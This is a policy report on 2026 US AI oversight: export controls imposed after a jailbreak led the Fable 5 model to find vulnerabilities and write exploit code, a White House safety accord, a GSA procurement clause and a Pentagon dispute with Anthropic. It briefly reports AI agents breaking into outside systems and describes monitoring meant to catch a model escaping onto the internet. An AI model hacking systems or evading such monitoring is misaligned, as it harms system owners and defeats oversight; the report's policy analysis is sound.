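Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was meant for the general public. Before the launch, testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside organisations looked for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a whole class of safeguards. Anthropic told Quartz (2026) that none of them found one. Amazon researchers then found a narrower method that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Commerce Department imposed the export controls after learning of the researchers' report.

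Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this revealed no special danger, because older and weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. When Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, ended the controls, he wrote that the company had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models.

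In OpenAI's case, two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the science office, asked the company to limit its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had planned an open launch. It instead restricted GPT-5.6 for 13 days to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI described this arrangement as voluntary, but according to unnamed sources cited by Tom's Hardware, Lutnick also phoned its chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against a public release without prior approval.

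### Licensing or voluntary cooperation

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this is licensing in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and he returned to the subject in Lawfare in October. In his view, the government now determines what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but thinks the steps do in combination. He sees the Fable 5 shutdown as an implicit threat to every other developer, so he thinks OpenAI's consent to a request two weeks later was not really free.

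Conner worries more about abuse. In his hypothetical examples, a president secretly makes one political party a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other, or delays a model that competes with a company his family has invested in. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

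Some on the right agree with this assessment. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary licensing regime and said that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to get approval.

The administration's reply starts with section 3(c). A White House official told Quartz (2026) that the government was working with the labs on "shared approaches" to the technology's challenges. On this account, the order opened a channel for cooperation, and the action against Anthropic was a separate emergency measure under export law. An official told Politico that the government had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only as "a last resort". The legal distinction is sound, but the remark to Politico also suggests that officials were ready to compel a company that refused their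 request, which is close to what Conner alleges.

Under an ordinary licensing law, such as the one proposed in the MONITOR Act, a company needs an official's permission before it acts, and the official can refuse. GPT-5.6 fits that description fairly well, since OpenAI delayed its general launch until, according to Axios, the administration gave it the "green light". Fable 5 fits less well. Anthropic launched it without any known approval and then had to withdraw it, which is more like a product recall, although Lutnick said afterwards that the government had worked to "analyze and approve" the model. Google's release fits the administration's account, because Google gave early access and the government is not known to have done anything further.

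In the summer of 2026, the government had something close to a veto over models with hacking abilities like those of Mythos, but that power came from export law rather than the order. Three cases are too few to show a settled system, and none shows how officials apply the finished framework. The best evidence would come from a case in which a developer declined a request to wait. If the government then let the launch go ahead, Conner's argument would be much weaker, while another shutdown would largely confirm it.

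An informal veto can also be harder on a company than a statutory licence, because a licence usually comes with a right of appeal. The order may make a formal system easier to build later. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the benchmark as scaffolding for a mandatory regime, since the government would already have a way to measure which models are dangerous and Congress would only need to add the legal duty.

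### Whether secrecy favours the largest developers

According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the coalition that wrote to the White House in September argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs while everyone else works without knowing the terms. Three leading developers helped to edit those terms. A start-up that missed the briefing can't tell whether the framework might cover its next model or what it would give up by volunteering. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry fears that such companies will stay out. Makers of open models also worry that customers may come to prefer closed products that look "government-approved".

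But a company outside the framework avoids the delay and the intrusion. Nolan notes that exemption could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. The known cases so far support this, because the delays fell on Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers. The advantage would shift if hospitals, banks or federal agencies began to treat review as a mark of quality, or if trusted partners gained a lead over competitors by using the best models first.

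Keeping the tests themselves secret is easier to defend, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. That reasoning doesn't apply to the confidentiality terms or the application procedure. The Atlantic Council similarly accepts that some technical details may need to stay classified, but argues that the criteria that expose a company to restriction should be public.

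### Planning around a classified threshold

The order expressly allows a developer to ask the government whether a model is covered while it is still in development. The answer may not reveal where the threshold lies, but it helps the developer plan the launch. Published comparisons are a rough substitute for asking. OpenAI and the administration both considered GPT-5.6 to be about as capable as Mythos 5, so a closed model that matches either of them at hacking will probably attract the government's attention. This comparison will quickly become outdated if the meaning of "state-of-the-art" changes with each new release.

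The developer's release schedule should allow for the full 30 days, plus an early-access stage of unknown length. Because officials want a nearly finished model, the developer has to complete most of its own safety work before the review starts. If its staff will lose access during the review, the developer should decide beforehand who can still fix bugs. Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine the confidentiality and intellectual-property terms closely before opting in. The Congressional Research Service says that a federal collection of sensitive model details could attract attackers.

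A model can pass a review and still be taken off the market, as Anthropic's was three days after launch. Anthropic reportedly had about 90 minutes to comply with the export order, and it could not restrict access by nationality. A developer that could might keep part of its service running under a similar order, though checking identities costs money and puts off some customers.

This uncertainty also affects businesses that build on these models. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the review window could delay these businesses' access to new capabilities. A company that depends on one frontier model would be wise to keep an older one ready and to avoid promising customers a feature that only an unreleased model can provide.

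## The September 2026 White House safety accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page promise by six companies about how they will check their own models. President Trump and senior executives of the companies signed it on September 29, 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. No court or agency can enforce the accord itself. On December 3, the companies agreed on dates for the first steps, the earliest of which is December 31.

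### The four commitments

Most of the text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). First, each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after deployment. The monitoring covers areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and the company must also ensure that its models do not hack into systems or use them in unintended ways. Second, an internal team will have the authority to check that these controls work and that any problems are fixed. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors will hear from the staff who run the controls, the internal team, and the outside auditor or evaluator.

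If a model under test finds a way onto the open internet, the monitoring should detect it. If the monitoring fails, the internal team should find out why, and the auditor should notice if the team's explanation is wrong. The board committee gets reports from all of them, which makes it harder for an executive facing a launch deadline to hide bad news.

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said Zuckerberg had begun thinking about a pact at a White House state dinner the week before.

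The signatories accepted that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They said they would carry out the steps whether or not the law required them. This doesn't commit them to support a bill, but a signatory would find it awkward to tell Congress that outside audits are unworkable.

### The SI Force and the December dates

The administration's Super Intelligence task force, the SI Force, oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Department of War; Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief; and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run the working group on the accord,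 and that Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches and jailbreaks.

On October 15, the SI Force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, or until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report from the President's council of science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects: threats to computer systems and essential services; biological threats and technology with both peaceful and harmful uses; and "model control and accountability". Officials did not take up new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited.

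That week the four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The SI Force has no statutory power to fine companies, but they had reason to take the warning seriously because the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when officials met all six signatories. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment to board review is weaker, since each company only "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by January 31 to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's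 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

A company must hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor will check, which is a little odd.

### What remains undefined

Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord gives examples of the areas to be monitored, not a complete list, and the December statement refers only to "critical areas". Neither text sets a level of risk at which a company must delay or withdraw a model.

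The signatories haven't agreed on what qualifies someone to be an auditor, or how financially independent of the company the auditor must be. They haven't promised to publish the findings, and the accord has no penalty for a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor. A developer could say it had kept the accord whether it gave a specialist testing group months of access and let it publish its findings, or hired a consultancy to interview staff for a week and kept the report private.

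The four layers resemble the checks that large listed companies have on their accounts: internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. But the accord lacks the legal oversight and penalties that apply in accounting. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to register and inspect the auditors of public companies. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. AI auditors have no equivalent supervisor, and they don't yet agree on how to test whether a model is safe.

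### The 2023 commitments and how well companies kept them

The Biden White House obtained similar promises in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. Apple followed in July 2024. The companies made eight commitments. Besides those in the table, they promised to share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, study AI's harms to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change.

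| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 by July 2024 | 6 |
| Testing | By staff and outside experts before release | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Check on the company's controls | None specified | Internal team and independent auditor |
| Board oversight | None specified | Independent committee |
| Theft of model weights | Security for unreleased weights | No specific promise |
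| Public information | Reports on models' abilities and limits; ways to identify AI-made audio and images | No specific promise |

The 2023 list covered more subjects and committed companies to giving the public more information, while the accord focuses more on who checks the companies. Amazon and Microsoft signed only the 2023 list.

Jennifer Wang and colleagues tested the 2023 promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its behaviour. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

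These scores measure disclosure, so a company that never described its excellent security would get no credit for it. Some secrecy about defences is reasonable, and the 17% doesn't prove that most companies were careless with their weights. The average also includes companies that mostly build on other developers' models, which some of the commitments didn't fit well. The study doesn't show whether the promises changed anything, since a company might have tested its models anyway. Still, two years on, outsiders couldn't tell whether most signatories had kept their promise on weights. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should have to disclose how they meet such commitments, in a form others can verify.

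Timing was another weak point. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but did not publish its first safety report on the model until about three weeks later. Google called the early version experimental. The company faced criticism but no penalty, because the 2023 commitments had none.

The accord's outside auditors could provide the verification that was missing in 2023. But without publication, later researchers would have even less to score than Wang's team had.

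### When a broken promise has legal consequences

A company that breaks the accord can still face legal action over what it tells others about the accord. Broadly, the FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2020 it accused the video-call company Zoom of falsely telling users that their meetings had end-to-end encryption. The settlement required Zoom to set up a security programme and undergo regular outside assessments.

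The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. If an AI company lied about its audits, the FTC would probably first obtain an order requiring real ones, which would make the voluntary promise binding for that company alone.

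The signatories said in the accord that the controls would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. That makes it harder for a developer to argue that the accord was a political statement to the President rather than a claim to consumers. A stronger defence is that an unkept promise, unlike a false claim about the present, isn't necessarily a lie.

As vice chair of the SI Force, Ferguson will know a good deal about how companies are carrying out the accord, but as FTC chairman he would have to decide whether to sue over an agreement that the President is proud of. State attorneys general have similar powers over deceptive statements, and California's frontier law separately bans some false statements about catastrophic risk.

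The second audience is investors. Securities law prohibits misleading them about facts that matter to the value of their shares, including in private fundraising. A company selling shares to the public for the first time faces a stricter standard and can be liable for a serious misstatement in its registration documents even if the mistake was innocent. That matters to Anthropic. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the company's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning helps protect a company, but it can mislead investors if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. Alphabet, Google's parent, agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to shareholders who said it had done this with a privacy flaw.

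Courts often dismiss suits over vague statements, such as a company's claim to value ethics, because no sensible investor relies on them. Specific statements are riskier. In 2023, after a major hack, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the software company SolarWinds for fraud, partly over a web page describing its password and access controls. A judge threw out most of the case in 2024 but let the claim over that page proceed. The SEC dropped the suit in November 2025, but its legal theory remains viable.

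The contract with the auditor will create the most direct duties. If it entitles the auditor to see a model's test logs, the auditor can sue when the company withholds them. The public generally can't enforce such a contract, and outsiders can't easily sue an auditor for careless work. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make accountants liable for negligence to everyone who might read their report, though it left them liable for fraud. Confidentiality terms may also determine whether anyone outside the company learns what the auditor found.

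Companies must also be careful about what they tell the SI Force, because knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is a crime, even if the company volunteered the information.

No regulator is known to have used any of these powers against a frontier developer for breaking the 2023 commitments or the accord. Most FTC and SEC cases on AI have concerned exaggerated claims about what a product could do. In March 2024, two investment advisers paid the SEC a combined $400,000 for overstating their use of AI. The FTC began investigating OpenAI in 2023 over data security and false statements about people, but no public case is known to have followed. Private plaintiffs have come closer. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that it cut short safety testing of GPT-4o to beat a competitor's launch. Their claims rest mainly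 on product liability and negligence, which don't require proof of a broken promise.

### A first step or self-policing

Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". There is a good case for that view, because rivals who agree on little else have accepted outside auditors and board oversight. They set dates for both within ten weeks, while Congress was still debating its bills. The audits should produce some experience of what AI auditors can usefully check, which legislators will need if they ever make audits compulsory. In defence cybersecurity, by comparison, the Pentagon had an existing standard to write into its contracts.

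Critics who say the accord leaves companies to police themselves can quote Trump, who praised their "tremendous self-policing". Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". One of the signatories reportedly drafted the text, and each company picks its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards. The signatories also have political ties to the administration meant to oversee them. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll shortly before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

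The accord could also weaken the case for a law if politicians treat the problem as solved. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said after the signing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

"Self-policing" accurately describes the accord's legal force. But a promise to hire an auditor by a set date is easier to check than most of what companies promised in 2023, and a company that has hired nobody by January will have to explain itself to the SI Force and perhaps to its investors. The quality of the audits is much harder to judge from outside. If the first auditors can publish serious criticism and the companies act on it, Amodei's description will look right. If the reports are not published, the public will have to rely on the companies' word, as it did after 2023.

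## The federal purchasing agency's contract clause for language models

A supplier that accepts clause GSAR 552.239-7001 has a contractual duty to follow it, whereas the White House accord depends on six companies keeping their word. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, put the clause into effect on October 19, 2026. (GSAR is the agency's acquisition regulation.) The clause applies when an agency buys a language model, or a product built on one, that will handle government data. Most of its terms control what suppliers may do with the data, what they must disclose about the model and how the government can test it. Suppliers still choose nearly all of their own guardrails, the limits on what a model will do.

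### The budget office memoranda

The clause implements instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB memoranda bind agencies but not their suppliers, so a company has to follow the instructions only once an agency writes them into its contract.

OMB issued two of the three relevant memoranda in April 2025. Under M-25-21, which covers how agencies use AI, an agency must test an AI system and write an impact assessment before using it as a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Much of the information for that assessment has to come from the vendor. M-25-22, which covers how agencies buy AI, tells them to avoid dependence on a single vendor and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. It also favours American products, and Ward & Berry's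 *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* links GSA's first draft to that preference.

Memo M-26-04, from December 2025, implements an executive order that Trump signed in July 2025 against what he called "woke AI". The order lets agencies buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and the memo explains how agencies should put these principles into contracts. The order also requires a vendor to pay for removing its model if it breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time.

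### Three versions in seven months

GSA released the first draft of its clause on March 6, 2026, soon after the administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in a dispute over limits on their use, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies buy from. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) reports that GSA used the catalogue's routine update process instead of ordinary rulemaking, and at first gave suppliers two weeks to comment.

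GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered every kind of AI. It gave the government a licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also stated that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights. A vendor could therefore keep refusals that a model had learned in training, but probably not a separate filter that enforced the vendor's usage policy.

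The second draft, which GSA published on June 17, covered only language models. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments until August 3 and left open whether the agency would proceed by deviation, formal rulemaking or both. In late September, GSA chose a class deviation from its usual purchasing regulations.

The table's March entries come from GSA's own text. The June entries come mainly from PolicyRisk's automated summary, *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026), and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The October entries come from Will's FedScoop article, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), and the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language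 of AI Contract Clause*. A dash means no reported change from the previous version.

| Subject | March 6 draft | June 17 draft | In effect from October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and systems | All contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a language model processes government data, except common products with built-in AI | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, including document tools; contractors' internal use generally exempt |
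| Training on government data | Banned | Banned | — |
| Ownership of outputs | Government owns inputs, outputs and custom work | Contractor keeps its earlier "background data" | Outputs no longer include background data or third parties' proprietary data |
| American-made AI | American systems only, with no foreign components | Preference for US-incorporated companies; no components under adversary governments' control | Contractors need not pass foreign-control terms down for fully open models or open-source components |
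| Any lawful use | Licence for any lawful purpose; no refusals based on vendor policy | Narrower licence | — |
| Neutrality | Unbiased AI principles, including a ban on partisan judgments | Principles kept | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity; documents about the principles on request |
| Incident notice | 72 hours, then daily updates | 72 hours, then daily updates | Also 72 hours for a material violation of the clause |
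| Notice of model changes | 7 days after identifying a harmful change; 30 or 15 days to try a successor model | — | Same periods, but a lighter duty if an outside supplier retires the model |
| Government testing | Automated tests at any time; suspension until the contractor fixes problems | Same | Automated tests; suspension at any time |
| Flow-down | Contractor answers for its providers | Separate clauses for four supplier roles | AI subcontractors that handle government data |
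| Precedence | Clause overrides the vendor's terms | — | Clause overrides them, including click-through terms |

The clause's scope narrowed in some ways and widened in others between the June draft and the October version. For example, the June draft exempted a word processor with a built-in language model, but the October version probably covers it if the AI is a material feature and works on the agency's documents.

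### What companies objected to

The March rule on American AI was the easiest to criticize, because few products could have met a ban on every foreign component. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, pointed out that even companies with American headquarters use training data from abroad, overseas developers and open-source components with contributors around the world. GSA dropped the ban in June. The PSC (2026), another contractors' association, welcomed that change and the narrower licence, but still wanted a phased timetable and narrower government ownership of data.

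GSA received more than 75 comments on the clause over the summer. Palantir, which builds data software for many agencies, asked GSA to withdraw it. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major complaints. These included complaints about the unbiased AI principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

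Nvidia also criticized how the June draft assigned duties to suppliers. The draft had separate flow-down clauses for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, warned that the draft would reach companies with no part in the government contract. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer. GSA largely adopted that idea. It deleted the four role definitions and now counts a supplier as a subcontractor only if it processes, transmits or otherwise handles government data.

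The companies got less of what they wanted on open models. The October clause relaxes the foreign-control terms for a "fully open" model, meaning one whose developer publishes its architecture, weights, code and training data. OLMo, from the nonprofit Ai2, comes close. The developers of most popular "open" models, including Meta's Llama family, publish the weights but not the training data, so these models don't get the exception. A developer that only publishes weights never sees government data, so it may not count as a subcontractor, but a contractor using its model would still have to check who controls it.

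The neutrality terms changed most between June and October, when GSA cut most mentions of the unbiased AI principles. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the change in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), saying it reflected how unworkable the requirement was. GSA could not remove the requirement completely while Trump's order stood. Contractors must still describe, on request, how they test for compliance with the principles, and the government can test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that phrase means and that people could read it very differently.

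Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thinks an official could still use the clause to put political pressure on a vendor, though less easily than under the drafts. The suspension power makes this more plausible. The June version let the government suspend a model until the contractor had fixed its performance problems, but the current one lets it suspend a model at any time. The practical difference may be small, because federal agencies can usually end contracts for their own convenience. But suspending a model is quicker than ending a contract, and an official no longer has to point to a performance problem to do it.

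### A contractor that resells another company's model

Suppose a small contractor sells an agency an assistant that summarises permit applications. The contractor wrote the software, which sends each application to a model that a frontier developer runs on its own servers. The clause applies because the model is central to the product and receives government data. The developer counts as a subcontractor because it handles that data.

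Before delivering anything, the contractor must use "best efforts" to vet the developer and must pass the clause down. It also needs evidence of compliance, such as a signed statement from the developer. The contractor can vet the developer on its own but can't make it sign. BSA, a trade association for software companies, objected to the June draft because contractors have no way to "flow up" duties to the companies that build the models. A large developer may offer the same terms to thousands of customers and see no reason to rewrite them for one contractor.

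The precedence rule doesn't solve that problem, because it puts the clause ahead of the contractor's own terms but doesn't change the contractor's separate agreement with the developer. If the developer's terms allow it to keep customers' prompts for longer than the government permits, the contractor could breach the clause even though the developer has kept to its agreement. The contractor should resolve any such conflict before it bids.

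Once the assistant is running, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model to give accurate answers and indicate uncertainty. The contractor can configure the assistant without the developer's help by writing careful instructions and supplying reliable reference documents, but only the developer can retrain the underlying model.

If the assistant works in several steps, the contractor must provide a summary of the recorded steps, such as which documents the assistant retrieved and which model handled the request. The contractor can log its own software's actions without help, but it relies on the developer to record and share steps inside the developer's service. Under the clause, the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". According to Zava, if the product lacks a required function when the contract begins, the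 contractor can provide an interim substitute while it makes best efforts to build that function.

The government can run its own automated tests on the assistant as its staff use it, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools. The contractor can open its own software to the testers, but their queries will also reach the developer's model. A developer that limits the number of queries or bans attempts to provoke harmful answers could obstruct the tests, so the contractor needs the developer's permission in advance.

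The contractor must tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakens the model's guardrails, makes it less truthful or increases bias. A developer can update a model without changing its name, so the contractor needs either the developer's promise to report changes or its own regular tests. A weakness in the rule is that the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the change, so a contractor that never checks may never have to report one.

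Under the clause, a contractor has lighter duties when an outside company controls a model's retirement. A contractor that controls its own model must make reasonable efforts to let the government try a major new version for at least 30 days before retiring the old one. When an outside company controls the retirement, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it is available.

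In a real example that Zava gives, Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026, that it would retire one of its Sonnet models on November 30. A contractor with the clause would have had until October 7 to tell its agency. The agency would then have had 54 days to test the recommended replacement. It would have had that long only because Anthropic gave two months' notice, since the contractor could not have made Anthropic delay the retirement.

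A contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of discovering it, but it may not learn of a violation by the developer unless the developer reports it. The contractor therefore needs a supplier agreement that requires the developer to report violations sooner, perhaps within 24 hours. A false statement about compliance could also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, as happened with defence contractors before outside certification was introduced.

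At the end of the contract, the contractor must permanently delete the government's data and any custom work, and document the deletion in writing. This includes "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", as well as backups. (Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and that software uses for searching.) The contractor can clear its own servers, but it depends on the developer to delete and account for copies on the developer's servers.

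If the agency instead ends the contract because the contractor broke it, the contractor is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $2 million order, the cap would be $500,000, which could still be a lot of money for a small reseller.

The contractor could avoid many of these negotiations by running an open-weight model on its own secure servers. It would then control the data, the logs and the model's retirement date, but it would take on the developer's security work and probably give up some capability.

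### From deviation to regulation

Because GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, contracting officers could use it immediately. The January edition of the agency's deviation memo, GSA (2026), requires officers to apply such changes to new contracts from the effective date but gives them discretion over existing ones. GSA also planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on November 6. BuildSmart (2026), a blog of the law firm Bradley, discussed the March draft and advised companies to negotiate any changes before accepting the clause into existing contracts, because they probably couldn't do so afterward.

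The clause will remain GSA policy until the agency rescinds it or turns it into a regulation through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment. A regulation would be harder for a later administration to drop. Federal procurement law normally requires public comment on purchasing policies that impose significant costs on contractors. GSA took two rounds of comments on its drafts, but suppliers had no formal chance to comment on the October wording, including the new definitions of open models.

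GSA has promised formal rulemaking but had given no dates when Will reported on the clause in October. In late November, Zava still described it as yet to come. The council that writes the government-wide purchasing regulations offers a recent precedent. According to the law firm Schwabe, the council has replaced those regulations with temporary deviations and is now converting the deviations into permanent rules through public comment.

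That council could also write an AI clause for all agencies, which BuildSmart considers likely. The GSA clause already reaches well beyond GSA, because other agencies buy through GSA's contracts. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the June draft is intended for contracts including the Schedule, other government-wide contracts and OASIS+, a large programme for professional services. A government-wide rule would also cover purchases that agencies make on their own.

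### Guardrails, data and freedom of use

The clause mainly protects the government's data and its freedom to use, test and drop a product. The accounts of the October version mention no duty to block requests for help with weapons or to test a model for dangerous abilities before delivery. The March draft came closest to requiring guardrails, as it would have obliged contractors to make commercial efforts to detect and reduce illegal or prohibited content.

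The seven-day notice rule does cover changes to guardrails, but the supplier can report a change after weakening them, and the agency must then decide whether to keep using the model. The rule doesn't require a report from a supplier whose guardrails were weak from the start and haven't changed.

The March draft of the clause would have weakened guardrails, at least those set by a vendor's usage policy. Baker Botts said the draft reversed GSA's decade-long effort to accommodate commercial software terms. The later versions are milder because the licence is narrower, but the clause still overrides a vendor's conflicting terms. A vendor that wants to rule out a particular use, such as mass surveillance, would be safer negotiating that limit into the order than relying on a policy on its website. The March draft would have allowed such a change, because the agency and the contractor could agree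 to revise the licence paragraph for an individual order.

Some of the data terms also help with safety. An audit trail can show an agency that an AI agent opened files it had no reason to open, but only if the agency reads the logs, which the clause can't make it do. Deleting a custom model prevents anyone from stealing it later.

The testing terms could become more important. The government can use its own benchmarks to assess a model for "safety" and for "other factors determined by the Government". If CAISI, the federal testing unit, published a good test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, an agency could run it under the existing clause and suspend a model that did badly. The supplier would have no duty to pass, but the risk of suspension would give it a commercial reason to.

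The March draft would have required contractors to make commercial efforts to carry out, on request and "to the maximum extent possible", any OMB directive on AI systems issued during the contract. The White House could then have used a memorandum to add safety duties to existing contracts or to tell suppliers to loosen their guardrails.

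## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

The GSA clause lets suppliers choose most of their guardrails, but the Pentagon spent the winter of 2025–26 trying to get Anthropic to drop two of its own. Anthropic would not let the military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed every lawful use. When the talks failed, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August 2026, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

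### How the talks failed

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military contained both bans throughout but allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations. The bans were purely contractual. Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude and has no technical way to enforce them.

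In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy when he told officials in a memo to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. A developer could still refuse the term, but it would risk losing the business.

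Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out his reasons in emails to Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon. He thought Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law "was not written to address" what AI makes possible. For example, agencies can buy some records about Americans, such as location data, without a warrant, and an AI system could combine them into profiles of millions of people. US law doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, which requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

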